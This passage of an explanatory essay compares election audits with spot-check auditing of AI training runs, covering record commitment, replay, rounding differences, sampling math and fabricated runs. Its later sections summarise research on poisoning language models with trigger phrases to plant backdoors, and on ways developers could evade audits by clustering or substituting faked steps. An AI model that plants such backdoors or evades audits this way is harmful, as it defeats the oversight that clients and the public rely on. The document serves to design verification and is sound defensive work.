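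A dishonest machine could encrypt 500 instead of 1. To prevent this, the voting system in *STAR-Vote* (2012) attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each ballot, which shows that the ballot contains a valid vote and reveals nothing else about it. Several trustees share the power to decrypt the total, and they must prove they decrypted it correctly. Someone must also compare the list of votes with the list of people who voted, because officials could otherwise add votes in the names of people who didn't vote.

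Takoma Park, Maryland, used an end-to-end verifiable system for its city elections in 2009 and 2011. These systems work only if enough people do the checks and someone acts when a check fails. In 2015, about 280,000 people in New South Wales, Australia, voted through iVote, an online system that was not end-to-end verifiable but let voters phone in to hear their votes read back. The electoral commission announced that 1.7% of these voters had used the service and that none had found anything wrong. More than a year later, it emerged that 10% of attempts to check a vote had failed to retrieve any vote. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that the same error rate across all iVote ballots could have changed who won at least one seat.

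### The Benaloh challenge

The check that a vote was cast as intended is difficult because an encrypted vote for Alice looks just like an encrypted vote for Bob. Josh Benaloh, a cryptographer at Microsoft Research, devised a way for voters to test the machine:

1. The voter chooses Alice on the screen.
2. The machine encrypts the vote and prints the result, which it can no longer change.
3. Only now does the voter decide whether to cast this ballot or challenge it.
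4. If she casts it, the encrypted vote goes on the public list and she keeps the receipt.
5. If she challenges it, the machine must reveal r. Anyone can then put r and v = 1 into the formula and check that they produce the printed pair. The ballot is no longer secret, so the system cancels it and she starts again.

Suppose the machine secretly encrypted 0 instead of 1. To pass the challenge, it would need a different r that turns a vote of 1 into the pair it printed. No such r exists, because the first number in the pair, gʳ, already fixes r. The voter can run this check with a program from any source she likes, so she does not need to trust the machine's software.

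A voter can challenge as many ballots as she wants before casting one. The machine has to commit to each encryption before she decides whether to challenge or cast the ballot, so it cannot alter only the ballots that will count. If it alters 1% of ballots at random and voters challenge 300, the chance that they catch at least one altered ballot is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

However, only the voter knows which name she touched. If she says she chose Alice but the opened ballot contains a vote for Bob, officials cannot tell whether the machine changed her vote, she made a mistake or she is lying. A proposal for Brazil, presented at the 2025 seminar, would have auditors supervise challenges that use simulated votes.

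Many voters also find these checks a burden. At the same seminar, Peter Ryan argued that voters may not need to throw away the ballots they test. If the system encrypts an opened ballot again with new random numbers before posting it, the voter can check the same ballot she casts without being able to prove how she voted. In some systems, independent auditors could check the encryptions before the election, so voters would not have to.

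### Publishing records without revealing votes

Comparison audits of paper ballots can also compromise secrecy, because the public needs to see the machines' records to check that they add up. A sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, had 18 contests and over 589,000 possible combinations of votes. A vote buyer could tell someone to vote for a particular mayoral candidate and fill in the other contests in an unusual pattern, then look for that pattern in the published records.

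SOBA prevents this by splitting up each record. Officials publish a separate file for each contest, listing every vote beside a code that hides which ballot it came from. The code is

y = H(b, u)

where H is a hash function, b is the ballot's number and u is a long secret random number called a salt. Without the salt, anyone could hash all the ballot numbers and see which one matched each code. The public can count the votes in each file but cannot piece whole ballots together.

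When the draw selects a ballot, the official shows the paper and reveals its salts. Observers use the salts to calculate the codes, find the matching votes in the files and compare them with the paper. The official cannot claim that a code belongs to a different ballot, because the published code commits the official to the original ballot's number.

An official might try to hide an error by losing the ballot. If nobody can find it, the auditors assume it showed a vote for the runner-up in every contest. If a code is missing from a file, they assume the machine recorded a vote for the reported winner. The official therefore gains nothing by withholding evidence. An auditor of a training run could likewise treat a missing checkpoint as a failed check.

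VAULT, short for Verifiable Audits Using Limited Transparency, uses encryption instead of separate files. Officials publish an encrypted record of every ballot, and anyone can check that the records add up to the announced totals. Officials then decrypt only the records in the audit sample so they can be compared with the paper ballots.

Even the totals can reveal how people voted. If someone orders a voter to support an unpopular candidate and that candidate receives no votes, that person knows the voter disobeyed. In the risk-limiting tally that Jamroga and colleagues propose, officials decrypt votes in random order only until they have strong evidence of who won. The voter can then claim that her vote is among those still sealed. In a two-candidate contest where everyone votes the same way, decrypting 13 votes is enough for a risk limit of 0.1%.

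In a close race, officials might have to open nearly every vote, so they would need another method, such as a cryptographic calculation that reveals only the winner. Risk-limiting tallies also do less to prevent vote buying, since a willing seller may follow the buyer's instructions in the hope that the vote is opened. Some may object that leaving votes uncounted is undemocratic. One reply is that every vote has an equal chance of being opened.

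### Can testing the machines replace an audit?

Some voters use a ballot-marking device, a computer that takes their choices on a touchscreen and prints a paper ballot. These devices help people who cannot see or mark a paper ballot, and some places, such as Georgia and Los Angeles County, bought them for all in-person voters. A hacked device could show a vote for Alice on the screen but print a vote for Bob. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* that a post-election audit cannot detect this, because the paper ballot itself is wrong.

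Voters can read the printout before casting it. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) concludes that they mostly don't check it, although they mostly can. Stark and Xie (2019), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, report that voters generally spend less than three seconds on it, while comparing it reliably with a written list of choices takes three to six minutes. A voter who does notice an error cannot prove that the machine made it.

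Officials could test the machines to try to establish that they work. All US states require a test before each election, in which officials enter known votes and check the results, but Walker, Bajaj and colleagues (2022) found in *Logic and Accuracy Testing* that the rigour of these tests varies greatly. Officials could also run such tests on election day while people are voting, or watch for an unusual number of voters asking for a new ballot.

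Stark and Xie argue that none of these methods can reliably detect a change in the outcome. If a device altered 1% of ballots at random, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of catching it, but a device can serve only about 140 people a day. Officials could spread the tests over many devices if they knew that all of them ran the same software. But an attacker would not choose ballots at random, and could write software that changes votes only for people who use the audio interface or take more than ten minutes, which testers rarely do. Even with three contests and two candidates in each, Stark and Xie count more than six million ways to use the device.

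Counting spoiled ballots, which voters hand back for replacement, is no easier. Suppose that machines alter 0.5% of votes, enough to shift the margin by one percentage point, and that 7% of the affected voters notice and ask for a new ballot. Suppose also that 0.5% of voters normally spoil a ballot. Among 451,411 voters, officials would expect 2,257 spoiled ballots if the machines recorded votes correctly and 158 more if they altered them. Stark and Xie calculate that this is the smallest electorate in which officials could keep the chances of a false alarm and a missed attack both at 5%. In 2020, turnout was below 10,000 in about half of US counties.

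In *On the security of ballot marking devices*, Wallach (2019) answers an earlier version of this argument. He accepts the mathematics but objects that it relies on very small elections. The number of live tests needed to detect a given rate of cheating does not grow with the electorate, so large counties can run enough of them. In Harris County, Texas, where 1.2 million people voted in 2018, 500 tests would mean fewer than one a day at each early voting centre, and would have a 99.3% chance of catching machines that altered 1% of votes. To make the tests resemble real voting, officials could write scripts based on past ballots and the machines' logs of how long voters took.

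Wallach concedes that this would not protect small local contests. Voters in Baytown, a city in Harris County, cast about 9,000 votes on the city's own propositions. If an attacker changed 400 of them, 300 tests spread across the county would have only a 10% chance of detecting it. For large contests, his case depends on whether officials can imitate voters well enough that malicious software cannot pick out the tests. Stark and Xie doubt they can, because an attacker may have spied on earlier elections, while officials cannot legally watch people vote. An earlier version of their paper, *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes*, distinguishes finding no evidence of a problem, which is also the result of doing no tests, from finding evidence that no problem changed the outcome.

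Even a successful test would not reveal who won, because the correct votes no longer exist. Both sides accept that officials might have to hold a new election, and Wallach compares doing so to responding to a hurricane. Stark and Xie want as few people as possible to vote on these devices. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) expects the devices to remain in use and argues that good practice can reduce some of the risks.

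A Benaloh challenge avoids much of this difficulty because real voters do the testing, and they decide whether to test only after the machine has committed to its output. An attacker could still target groups of voters who rarely challenge. Testing an AI model with a well-known set of questions is weaker, because the questions can reveal that the model is being tested.

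## How can a training run be turned into a record that can be spot-checked?

Paper ballots give election auditors a record to check, but a training run leaves no equivalent, so the developer has to create a record during training. As in a Benaloh challenge, the developer must commit to the record before anyone chooses which parts to check.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed an early version of such a record. They wanted a company to be able to prove that it had trained a model if someone else claimed it, and to be able to check training done on outside computers that might return false results. The developer trains as usual but saves the weights at intervals and logs which examples went into each batch. A verifier picks some of the saved states, reruns the training from each one to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Jia and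 colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computation as the training itself.

Other researchers later showed that a dishonest developer can forge these records, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) report in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Newer designs require the developer to seal the whole record before the auditor draws a sample. The record must contain everything needed to resume training, not just the weights, and a replay must match it more closely than before.

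### From specification to replay

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) sets out a protocol for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a client's data. The protocol's stages also fit the small run from the first section, which had 1,000 steps and a checkpoint after every ten.

Before training starts, the developer publishes fingerprints of the starting model and the settings, and the client publishes the Merkle root of the dataset. The specification includes the number of steps, so the auditor knows there must be exactly 1,000 records to draw from. Election auditors get the equivalent count from the ballot manifest. The two sides also agree in advance on how the auditor will choose the sample, much as Mohanty and colleagues want the law to set the risk limit before anyone votes.

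During training, the developer writes a record of each step, like a marked ballot going into the box. The record contains fingerprints of the batch and of the complete training state before and after the step. It also lists the learning rate (which controls how far the weights move), the size of the update, and the loss (how badly the model predicted the batch). As in SOBA, the developer adds a secret random value, called a salt, and hashes the result. Each record also includes the previous record's fingerprint, so changing record 427 would change the fingerprint of every later record.

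To let an auditor repeat the next training step exactly, each checkpoint has to include the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data, the stage of the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator.

After the last step, the developer seals the record by publishing the final link of the chain, the Merkle root of all 1,000 records, and the fingerprint of the finished weights. The auditor checks the chain and acknowledges the seal, which establishes when the record was sealed. Election officials similarly seal the ballot boxes and publish the machines' results before the audit sample is drawn. The fingerprint of the finished weights ties the record to the model the client receives. Without it, the developer could hand over an accurate record of a different run.

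The auditor now needs random numbers that the developer could not have predicted. In the full design, these come from drand, a public service in which independent organisations jointly publish a new random number every few seconds. The auditor takes the first number published after the seal, b, and calculates

seed = H(b, final link of the chain)

where H is a hash function. An agreed program turns the seed into a list of steps, just as it would turn the digits from ten-sided dice into a list of ballots. The developer must not be able to prepare several seals, wait for the random number and submit whichever seal gives the most convenient sample. Other designs take their randomness from elsewhere, such as *SciCheck* (2026), which uses the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

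Suppose the draw selects step 427. The developer hands over the files needed to replay training from step 420, and the auditor checks that they match the seal. The auditor then replays training through step 427, comparing the result of each step with its record. This replay is equivalent to inspecting a ballot by hand. The developer fails the audit if anything differs or if a record or checkpoint is missing. If the auditor's software breaks down, the result is inconclusive.

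A replay gives weaker evidence than a ballot in one respect. An auditor who reads a ballot sees what the voter marked, regardless of how the machine handled the other ballots. A replay starts from a checkpoint that the developer saved, so it shows only that the next few steps follow from that checkpoint. If the developer inserted a false update at step 207 and did everything correctly afterwards, a replay of step 427 would still match. The auditor would find the fault only by drawing step 207 or one of the few later steps whose replay includes step 207.

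### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits a long sum into thousands of parts and adds them in parallel, and different types of GPU split it differently.

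*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Two makes of chip can produce different random numbers from the same seed, and changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training data.

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences build up. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software and random seed and with deterministic settings switched on, but the runs ended with different weights. Those settings make results repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across types.

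An auditor who insists on an exact match will reject some honest developers because of rounding differences. To avoid this, the auditor can allow a small difference, copy the developer's rounding, or require everyone to do the arithmetic in the same order.

### Allowing a small difference

*OVIG*, from June 2026, sets the allowed difference by experiment, for cases where a client pays a developer to train a model further. Before the developer starts, someone runs the first part of the training honestly on several types of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how changing each weight would affect the loss. The tests used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

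A committee of auditors later replays randomly chosen stretches of the run. For each stretch, they calculate the gradient on the same batch twice, once at the weights they ended up with and once at the weights the developer recorded. They sort the differences between the two gradients by size. The median, the 90th percentile, the largest difference and about twenty other percentiles must each be below a limit. A single overall limit could miss a change concentrated in a few weights. The committee compares gradients instead of weights because training software often shrinks or caps an update before applying it, which can make tampering harder to see.

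The limits are three times what the honest runs produced. Even without this margin, they rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in any test. Limits measured on one dataset also worked fairly well on another, although in the worst case they rejected 1.1% of honest stretches.

In tests on language and image models, the check caught every tampered stretch it examined. The tampering included leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with fewer digits than promised and altering the input. In a harder test, the developer knew the limits and tried to stay within them while steering a language model with 4 billion weights towards chosen wrong answers. This worked for 86% of the targets without the check and for none with it.

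These results are encouraging, but *OVIG* depends on the honesty of most of the committee and of whoever measured the limits. The developer loses part of a deposit after a failed audit, so the scheme also assumes that the developer cares about the money. The committee sees the training data. The design covers only tampering that shows up in the gradients, not attacks on the optimizer state. The limits may no longer hold if the model, hardware or training method changes substantially.

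The storage and computation it requires depend mainly on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. For a run of a million steps that changes about 25 million of the model's weights, saving a checkpoint after every step would take up 90.6 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Saving one every 2,000 steps would take up 46.5 gibibytes, about 2,000 times less. If a committee of five checked 5% of the stretches, the recording and checking would add 14.3% to the computation, not including the work of setting the limits. Checking only 1% would add about 3%, but a developer who cheated would be less likely to get caught, so the required deposit would rise from about $493 to $2,436.

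AFTUNE (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, *Trusting What You Cannot See*, March 2026) also allows for rounding differences, but it is designed for a client who never sees the model's weights. The replay runs in a secure enclave on the developer's side, and the client learns only whether the results agree.

Enclaves have too little memory for a large language model, so AFTUNE divides the run into small blocks. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next, and one block might cover four layers for eight training steps. The developer records what passes between neighbouring blocks and sends the client fingerprints of these records. After training, the client chooses some blocks, and the enclave recalculates each one separately. The client can choose them using its own random numbers, as long as the developer cannot learn those numbers before committing to the record.

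The client must trust the enclave and know what data the developer was supposed to use, which is easy here because the client supplied it. A member of the public auditing a developer's own training data would not have this advantage.

Recording the blocks made training take 11% to 28% longer for a model with 14 billion weights, and 18% to 36% longer for one with 8 billion. Larger blocks added less overhead but took longer to check, up to about two minutes each, and allowed more rounding error to build up. Jin and colleagues found that harmful changes to the weights were still far larger than this error. Storage may be a bigger problem, because the records took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. At that rate, 100,000 examples would need at least 6 terabytes.

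Clients can make fewer checks if they know what kind of cheating they are worried about. Jin and colleagues calculate that a client who checked 20% of the blocks at random would have only a 36% chance of detecting that the developer had tampered with 10% of the training examples. But false examples have to enter through the model's first layers, so a client who made half as many checks, all on blocks at that end of the model, would have a 98% chance.

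### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues removed the difference between the developer's and the auditor's results instead of allowing for it. Both calculate with more digits than they need and round after each layer, which usually gives them the same number. Occasionally one machine gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, which become 2 and 3 when rounded to whole numbers. To prevent this, the developer logs which way it rounded the numbers that were close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

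With this log, three types of GPU produced exactly the same weights for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step. The auditor needed only about 20 of the decisions in it, but the developer cannot tell beforehand which ones the auditor will need. *OVIG* estimates that this method would use more than a thousand times as much storage as its own method in the same setting.

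A dishonest developer could also choose the rounding decisions that led to the model it liked best. Few of these decisions make any difference, so its options would be limited, but Srivastava and colleagues leave open exactly what it could achieve.

In this scheme, the auditor repeats the whole run instead of drawing a sample. If the auditor's Merkle root differs from the developer's, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 101 checkpoints, this takes about seven comparisons. A judge can then determine which side is right by rerunning only the ten steps leading to that checkpoint. Repeating the whole run is closer to a full hand count than to a risk-limiting audit, but it could serve as the fallback for such an audit if someone can afford to train the model again.

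### Making every machine do the same arithmetic

Gensyn is a company that wants to train models on a network of many people's computers. Its researchers, Donaghy and colleagues, trained a language model called Open-1B so that an auditor can replay any step on ordinary hardware and get the same result, down to the last bit. The auditor can use an NVIDIA graphics card, a standard processor or an Apple computer.

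They did this by fixing the order of every sum, including sums that combine results from different GPUs, and by keeping the order of the data the same however many GPUs take part. An auditor with one machine does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and adds up the results in the original order. Where chips behave differently, all of them have to match the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so every other chip must do so too.

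Open-1B has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Gensyn published the data, a fingerprint for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the team used the repeated steps to check that the fingerprints matched. One machine could not feasibly replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

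The arithmetic was about five times slower than with ordinary software. Fingerprinting also took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step, although the team expects to remove most of this delay. Partly because of these slowdowns, the team trained Open-1B on a tenth as much data as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and it averaged 25.4 across a set of tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

The run's final fingerprint is only a commitment until auditors have replayed the steps, though Donaghy and colleagues describe it as proof that the training happened exactly as declared. The arithmetic library is also proprietary, so an auditor who uses it is trusting software from the company under audit. An independent version that follows the same rules could fix this.

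Exact replay takes fewer resources when the auditor uses the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. Large labs also have their own reasons to want exact replay. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese company's large language model, describes software that gives identical results each time with "minimal performance overhead". The company uses it to debug and to find out why runs become unstable. Auditors could use the same software without asking the company to change much about how it trains.

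Reinforcement learning used to be difficult to spot-check. One program has the model write answers, and another updates the model's weights according to how good the answers are. The two programs often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words, partly because the result can depend on which other requests a GPU is handling. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made the probabilities match exactly while adding only 3% to the time it takes to write each token.

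Auditors may also become able to replay a run without asking the developer to change anything. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round numbers and in what order they add them. Their system, *Hawkeye*, uses this to repeat a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training a language model, but a full replay would also have to reproduce all the other operations.

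### Trying out the full protocol

ReplayAudit requires an exact match on the same type of hardware. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched to the last bit. For the two smaller models, accuracy differed from that of ordinary training by no more than 0.011 percentage points.

Reproducible arithmetic made training a 7-billion-weight model 13% to 50% slower, with the largest slowdown on long texts. Fingerprinting and sealing the record added less than 1%, so most of the slowdown from making a run auditable comes from making it repeatable.

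The team also tried a complete audit on a 100-step run with a checkpoint every five steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. After sealing the record, they drew ten steps at random: 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74. The first seven passed. At step 35 the record gave the update size as zero, but the replay gave about 0.085, so the audit rejected the run and stopped before reaching step 51. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 found the faults there.

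This audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. The audit was long relative to the training because the auditor replayed 34 steps, counting repeats, of a run with only 100. A real run would have far more steps, and the auditor could replay a much smaller fraction of them.

The trial left out two parts of the design. It took its random numbers from the team's own computer instead of drand, so outsiders could not confirm that the draw was fair. It checked the fingerprint of each batch, but not whether the batch belonged to the dataset that the client had committed to. The team did use drand in a separate test on a tiny two-layer model, where the draw selected three of 20 steps, including the one the team had faked.

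Xia and colleagues asked whether auditors could save time by concentrating on suspicious steps. Their program ranks steps by how unusual the recorded update size and change in loss are. About 80% of the sample comes from the most unusual 15% of steps, unless there are too few of them, and the rest comes from all remaining steps. The ranking affects only which steps auditors replay, and a step fails only if the replay does not match the record.

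They made three dishonest versions of a 100-step training run of a model with 1.5 billion weights. For each version, they calculated how many steps an auditor would have to sample for a 90% chance of picking at least one bad step. They then timed audits of those sizes on an honest run, so that no audit would finish early by finding a fault.

| What the developer did | Bad steps among the 15 most unusual | Sample needed, guided | Sample needed, purely random | Change in audit time with guidance |
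|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupled the learning rate at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 12 | 37 | 49% less |
| Quadrupled the learning rate at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 6 | 20 | 67% less |
| Skipped 5 updates | 0 of 5 | 46 | 37 | 38% more |

Guidance helped when the cheating made the recorded figures look odd. The guided audit used 15 of its 46 draws on the most unusual steps, but the skipped updates did not stand out, so none were among those 15. Only the other 31 draws, made at random from the remaining 85 steps, could find a skipped update.

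An auditor would not know beforehand which of these situations applied. The sample sizes in the table come from knowing which steps were bad, and the timings come from a single short run. The developer also writes the figures that the ranking uses, and can make them look normal. In a calculation for a 200-step run with the figures smoothed at five bad steps, a guided audit needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for a purely random one. Replaying any of those five steps would expose the false figures, but the ranking would no longer lead the auditor to those steps.

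## How many checks are enough, and what can a sample miss?

If an auditor replays ten stretches of a training run and all ten match the record, the auditor still has no direct evidence about the other stretches. But the auditor can calculate a detection probability, which is the chance that a sample of this size would have included at least one fault if the run contained a given number of faults.

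### The chance of drawing a fault

Suppose the developer skipped ten of the small run's 100 stretches and made up the results, and the auditor draws ten different stretches at random. The first draw has a 90 in 100 chance of being genuine. If it is, 89 of the remaining 99 stretches are genuine, so the second draw has an 89 in 99 chance, and so on down to 81 in 91 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives a 33% chance that all ten are genuine, so the auditor has a 67% chance of drawing at least one made-up stretch.

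If k of N steps or stretches are faulty and the auditor draws n of them, the detection probability is

1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

Rivest (2006) uses this formula in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* to calculate how many precincts or voting machines to check, and Xia and colleagues apply it to training steps. In a run of 200 steps, ten random draws give a 41% chance of catching a developer who falsified ten steps, but only a 5% chance if the developer falsified one. Reaching a 95% chance takes 27 draws if 20 steps are faulty, 90 if five are faulty and 190 if only one is. These figures assume that the developer could not predict which steps would be drawn and that replaying a faulty step always exposes it.

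The calculation is simpler if the auditor puts each stretch back before drawing again. Every draw then has the same chance of missing, 1 − s, where s is the faulty share, and the detection probability becomes

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

In the example this gives 65% instead of 67%, because the auditor may draw the same stretch twice. The formula no longer includes the length of the run. Jin and colleagues get the same 65% for ten draws from 1,000 blocks of which 100 are bad. As in a ballot-polling audit, a sample of a given size works about as well on a huge run as on a small one if the faulty share is the same.

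To have a 95% chance of catching a run with 10% of its stretches fabricated, the auditor needs a number of draws, n, for which 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 is 28.4, this takes 29 draws, or 25 by the exact formula if the run has only 100 stretches. Rivest's shortcut, the Rule of Three, is to draw enough items to expect three faulty ones. That is about 30 draws for a faulty share of 10%, 300 for 1% and three million for one in a million.

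An auditor might instead check a fixed share of the steps, for example by giving each step an independent 1% chance of being sampled. Each faulty step then has a 99% chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one of k faulty steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. The auditor would have about a 92% chance of catching a developer who falsified 250 steps, and a 1% chance of catching one who falsified a single step. Here too, the chance of detection doesn't depend on the length of the run. By Rivest's rule, a 1% sample is large enough only if there are about 300 or more faults.

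A dishonest developer can lower these odds by putting the false steps close together. If the auditor replays ten of the 100 stretches in full, the chance of catching at least one of ten false steps is 67% when each is in a different stretch, but only 10% when all ten are in the same stretch.

### Trying the formula on fabricated runs

*SciCheck*, a November 2026 system that lets one scientist check another's training run, provides a test of the formula. The scientist who wants approval posts a blueprint that fixes the model's design, data and settings, then trains the model and commits to its checkpoints after each epoch, or pass through the data. A second scientist, the verifier, trains a reference model from the same blueprint and compares summary statistics for each step of the two runs, such as the size and spread of the gradient. Separately, the verifier replays ten random 50-step stretches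 of the submitted run.

The experiments covered 2,700 training runs of three kinds of network, which classified particle collisions, told cats from dogs or reconstructed images of handwritten digits. The networks had 100,000 to 500,000 weights, so a language model with 7 billion weights is at least 14,000 times larger.

Some of the simulated scientists were honest, while others corrupted the training labels or reversed the direction of randomly chosen parts of each gradient. *SciCheck* rejected every run with either kind of tampering, because both affected every step, so any replayed stretch exposed them. It also rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the cat-and-dog network, but no honest runs of the other two networks.

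The hardest runs to catch were partly fabricated. The scientist trained honestly at first, then stopped and filled in the rest of the record by copying statistics from the last real epoch and adding a little noise. For every step that never happened, the scientist committed the last real checkpoint again. By the formula, at most (1 − s)¹⁰ of these runs should pass a spot check of ten draws.

| Share of the run fabricated | Runs that should pass, at most | Runs that passed, depending on the network |
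|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated stretch, though with so few runs, that many misses could be mostly bad luck. In the remaining run, a draw landed on the stretch where the real training had stopped, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, so the replay came close enough to the record to pass.

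Statistical detectors could barely tell fabricated training runs from honest ones. Given one of each, three different detectors rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. One of them did recognise corrupted labels 98% to 100% of the time on two of the networks. They failed on the fabricated runs because the fabricated figures came from real training. A developer's published chart of falling losses is weak evidence for the same reason, since anyone who has trained one model can draw a plausible chart for another.

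Comparing statistics also took most of the computing, because the verifier's reference model needs a full training run of its own. Verification as a whole took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again. The spot check took less than 1.5 seconds and, used alone, was as accurate as the whole system on two of the networks and slightly more accurate on the third.

*SciCheck* has several limits besides the size of its models. If a scientist tampered with a single stretch, the spot check would catch it only 1.5% to 12% of the time. For some of the cat-and-dog runs, the allowed difference was as much as 84% of the distance the weights had moved during the stretch, leaving a lot of room for subtle tampering. None of the simulated scientists tried to design a record that would survive a replay. The design also does not check that the stretches join up and lead to the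 submitted model, so a scientist could commit to one run and hand over the model from another. Comparing the fingerprints where stretches meet would fix this.

The formula holds only if the scientist commits to the whole run before learning any of the draws. If the verifier announced the ten draws gradually, after each epoch, a scientist who had seen all ten would know that the rest of the run was safe to fabricate. The verifier could avoid this by giving every stretch its own independent chance of selection, so that the scientist could not use earlier draws to predict later ones. The experiments fixed the draw at the start of each run and did not include the planned public ledger.

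### The smallest error that matters

In the comparison audit of Alice's contest, 59 draws were enough because the auditors knew that at least 5,000 of the 100,000 records had to be wrong if she had not won. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025) defines this number for any voting system as the fewest ballot records that must be wrong if the reported outcome is wrong.

When voters rank the candidates, changing very few ballots can change the winner. In an example with 60 ballots, Dee beats Ali by four votes in the final round, but changing one ballot alters which candidate drops out first, and Ali wins. A small sample would probably miss an error in that ballot. However, the counting rules are public, so officials can usually calculate the smallest number of ballots that would change the result, or at least a safe lower limit, and then decide to count every ballot.

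Nobody knows how to make this calculation for a training run. Suppose a developer secretly trains a second model with a hidden flaw and swaps in its weights and optimizer state at step 900. The final model may well keep the flaw, although only one of the 1,000 recorded steps is false. An auditor who checked 100 steps individually would have a 10% chance of finding the false one.

Small changes to the data can also matter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, and otherwise behaved normally, when the data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100. The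 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on far more clean data.

If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays the same while datasets grow, the poisoned share shrinks and the auditor needs more draws. An auditor would have to read about 1.2% of the documents for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents, by Rivest's version of the rule for sampling without replacement. For the largest models, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that is about 3 billion tokens. The auditor would also have to recognise the poisoned document.

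Other experiments suggest the threat is less uniform. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a behaviour planted with 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens barely survived it. In a single training run, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted comments could make models favour one name over another. The effect grew with the share of poisoned text. After further training on example conversations, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. Damage to a model's general quality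 also increases with the poisoned share, according to Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*.

Some changes to a model require a substantial share of the data, but an auditor cannot know which kind of change a dishonest developer wanted to make. The figure of 250 documents is an experimental result for one simple behaviour, and somebody may find a way to produce that behaviour with fewer, so it doesn't give the auditor a guaranteed minimum the way a ten-point lead does.

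The chance of detection also depends on how the documents are spread across batches. If a developer slipped 250 undeclared documents into 250 different batches, an auditor who replayed 1% of the steps would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. The developer could try to lower that chance by packing the documents into fewer batches. But in another experiment, Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned examples were packed more densely, the model had to see more of them to learn the behaviour, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates. Having to add more documents would make the cheating easier to catch, but a developer who controls the whole run can avoid the problem by substituting the weights directly.

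Without a known margin, auditors also cannot tell how many mismatches are harmless. Election auditors know how many misread ballots it would take to change the winner, so if they find a few, they only need to check more ballots. A brief hardware error in one training step would probably make no noticeable difference to the finished model, but auditors who require an exact match would have to fail the run or rely on someone's judgement.

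### Totals and absences

Some claims about training have a margin. A claim that at least 95% of a developer's 100,000 documents are licensed is false only if more than 5,000 are unlicensed. An auditor can test this claim much as they would test an election result. A claim that no document contains a question from a particular test has no such margin, because a single document that does would make it false.

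The table shows how many randomly drawn documents an auditor would have to check at a 5% risk limit if none of them turned out to be a problem.

| Claim about the list | Fewest documents that would make it false | Documents to check |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% are licensed | 5,001 | 59 |
| At least 99% are licensed | 1,001 | about 300 |
| Fewer than ten contain a test question | 10 | about 25,900 |
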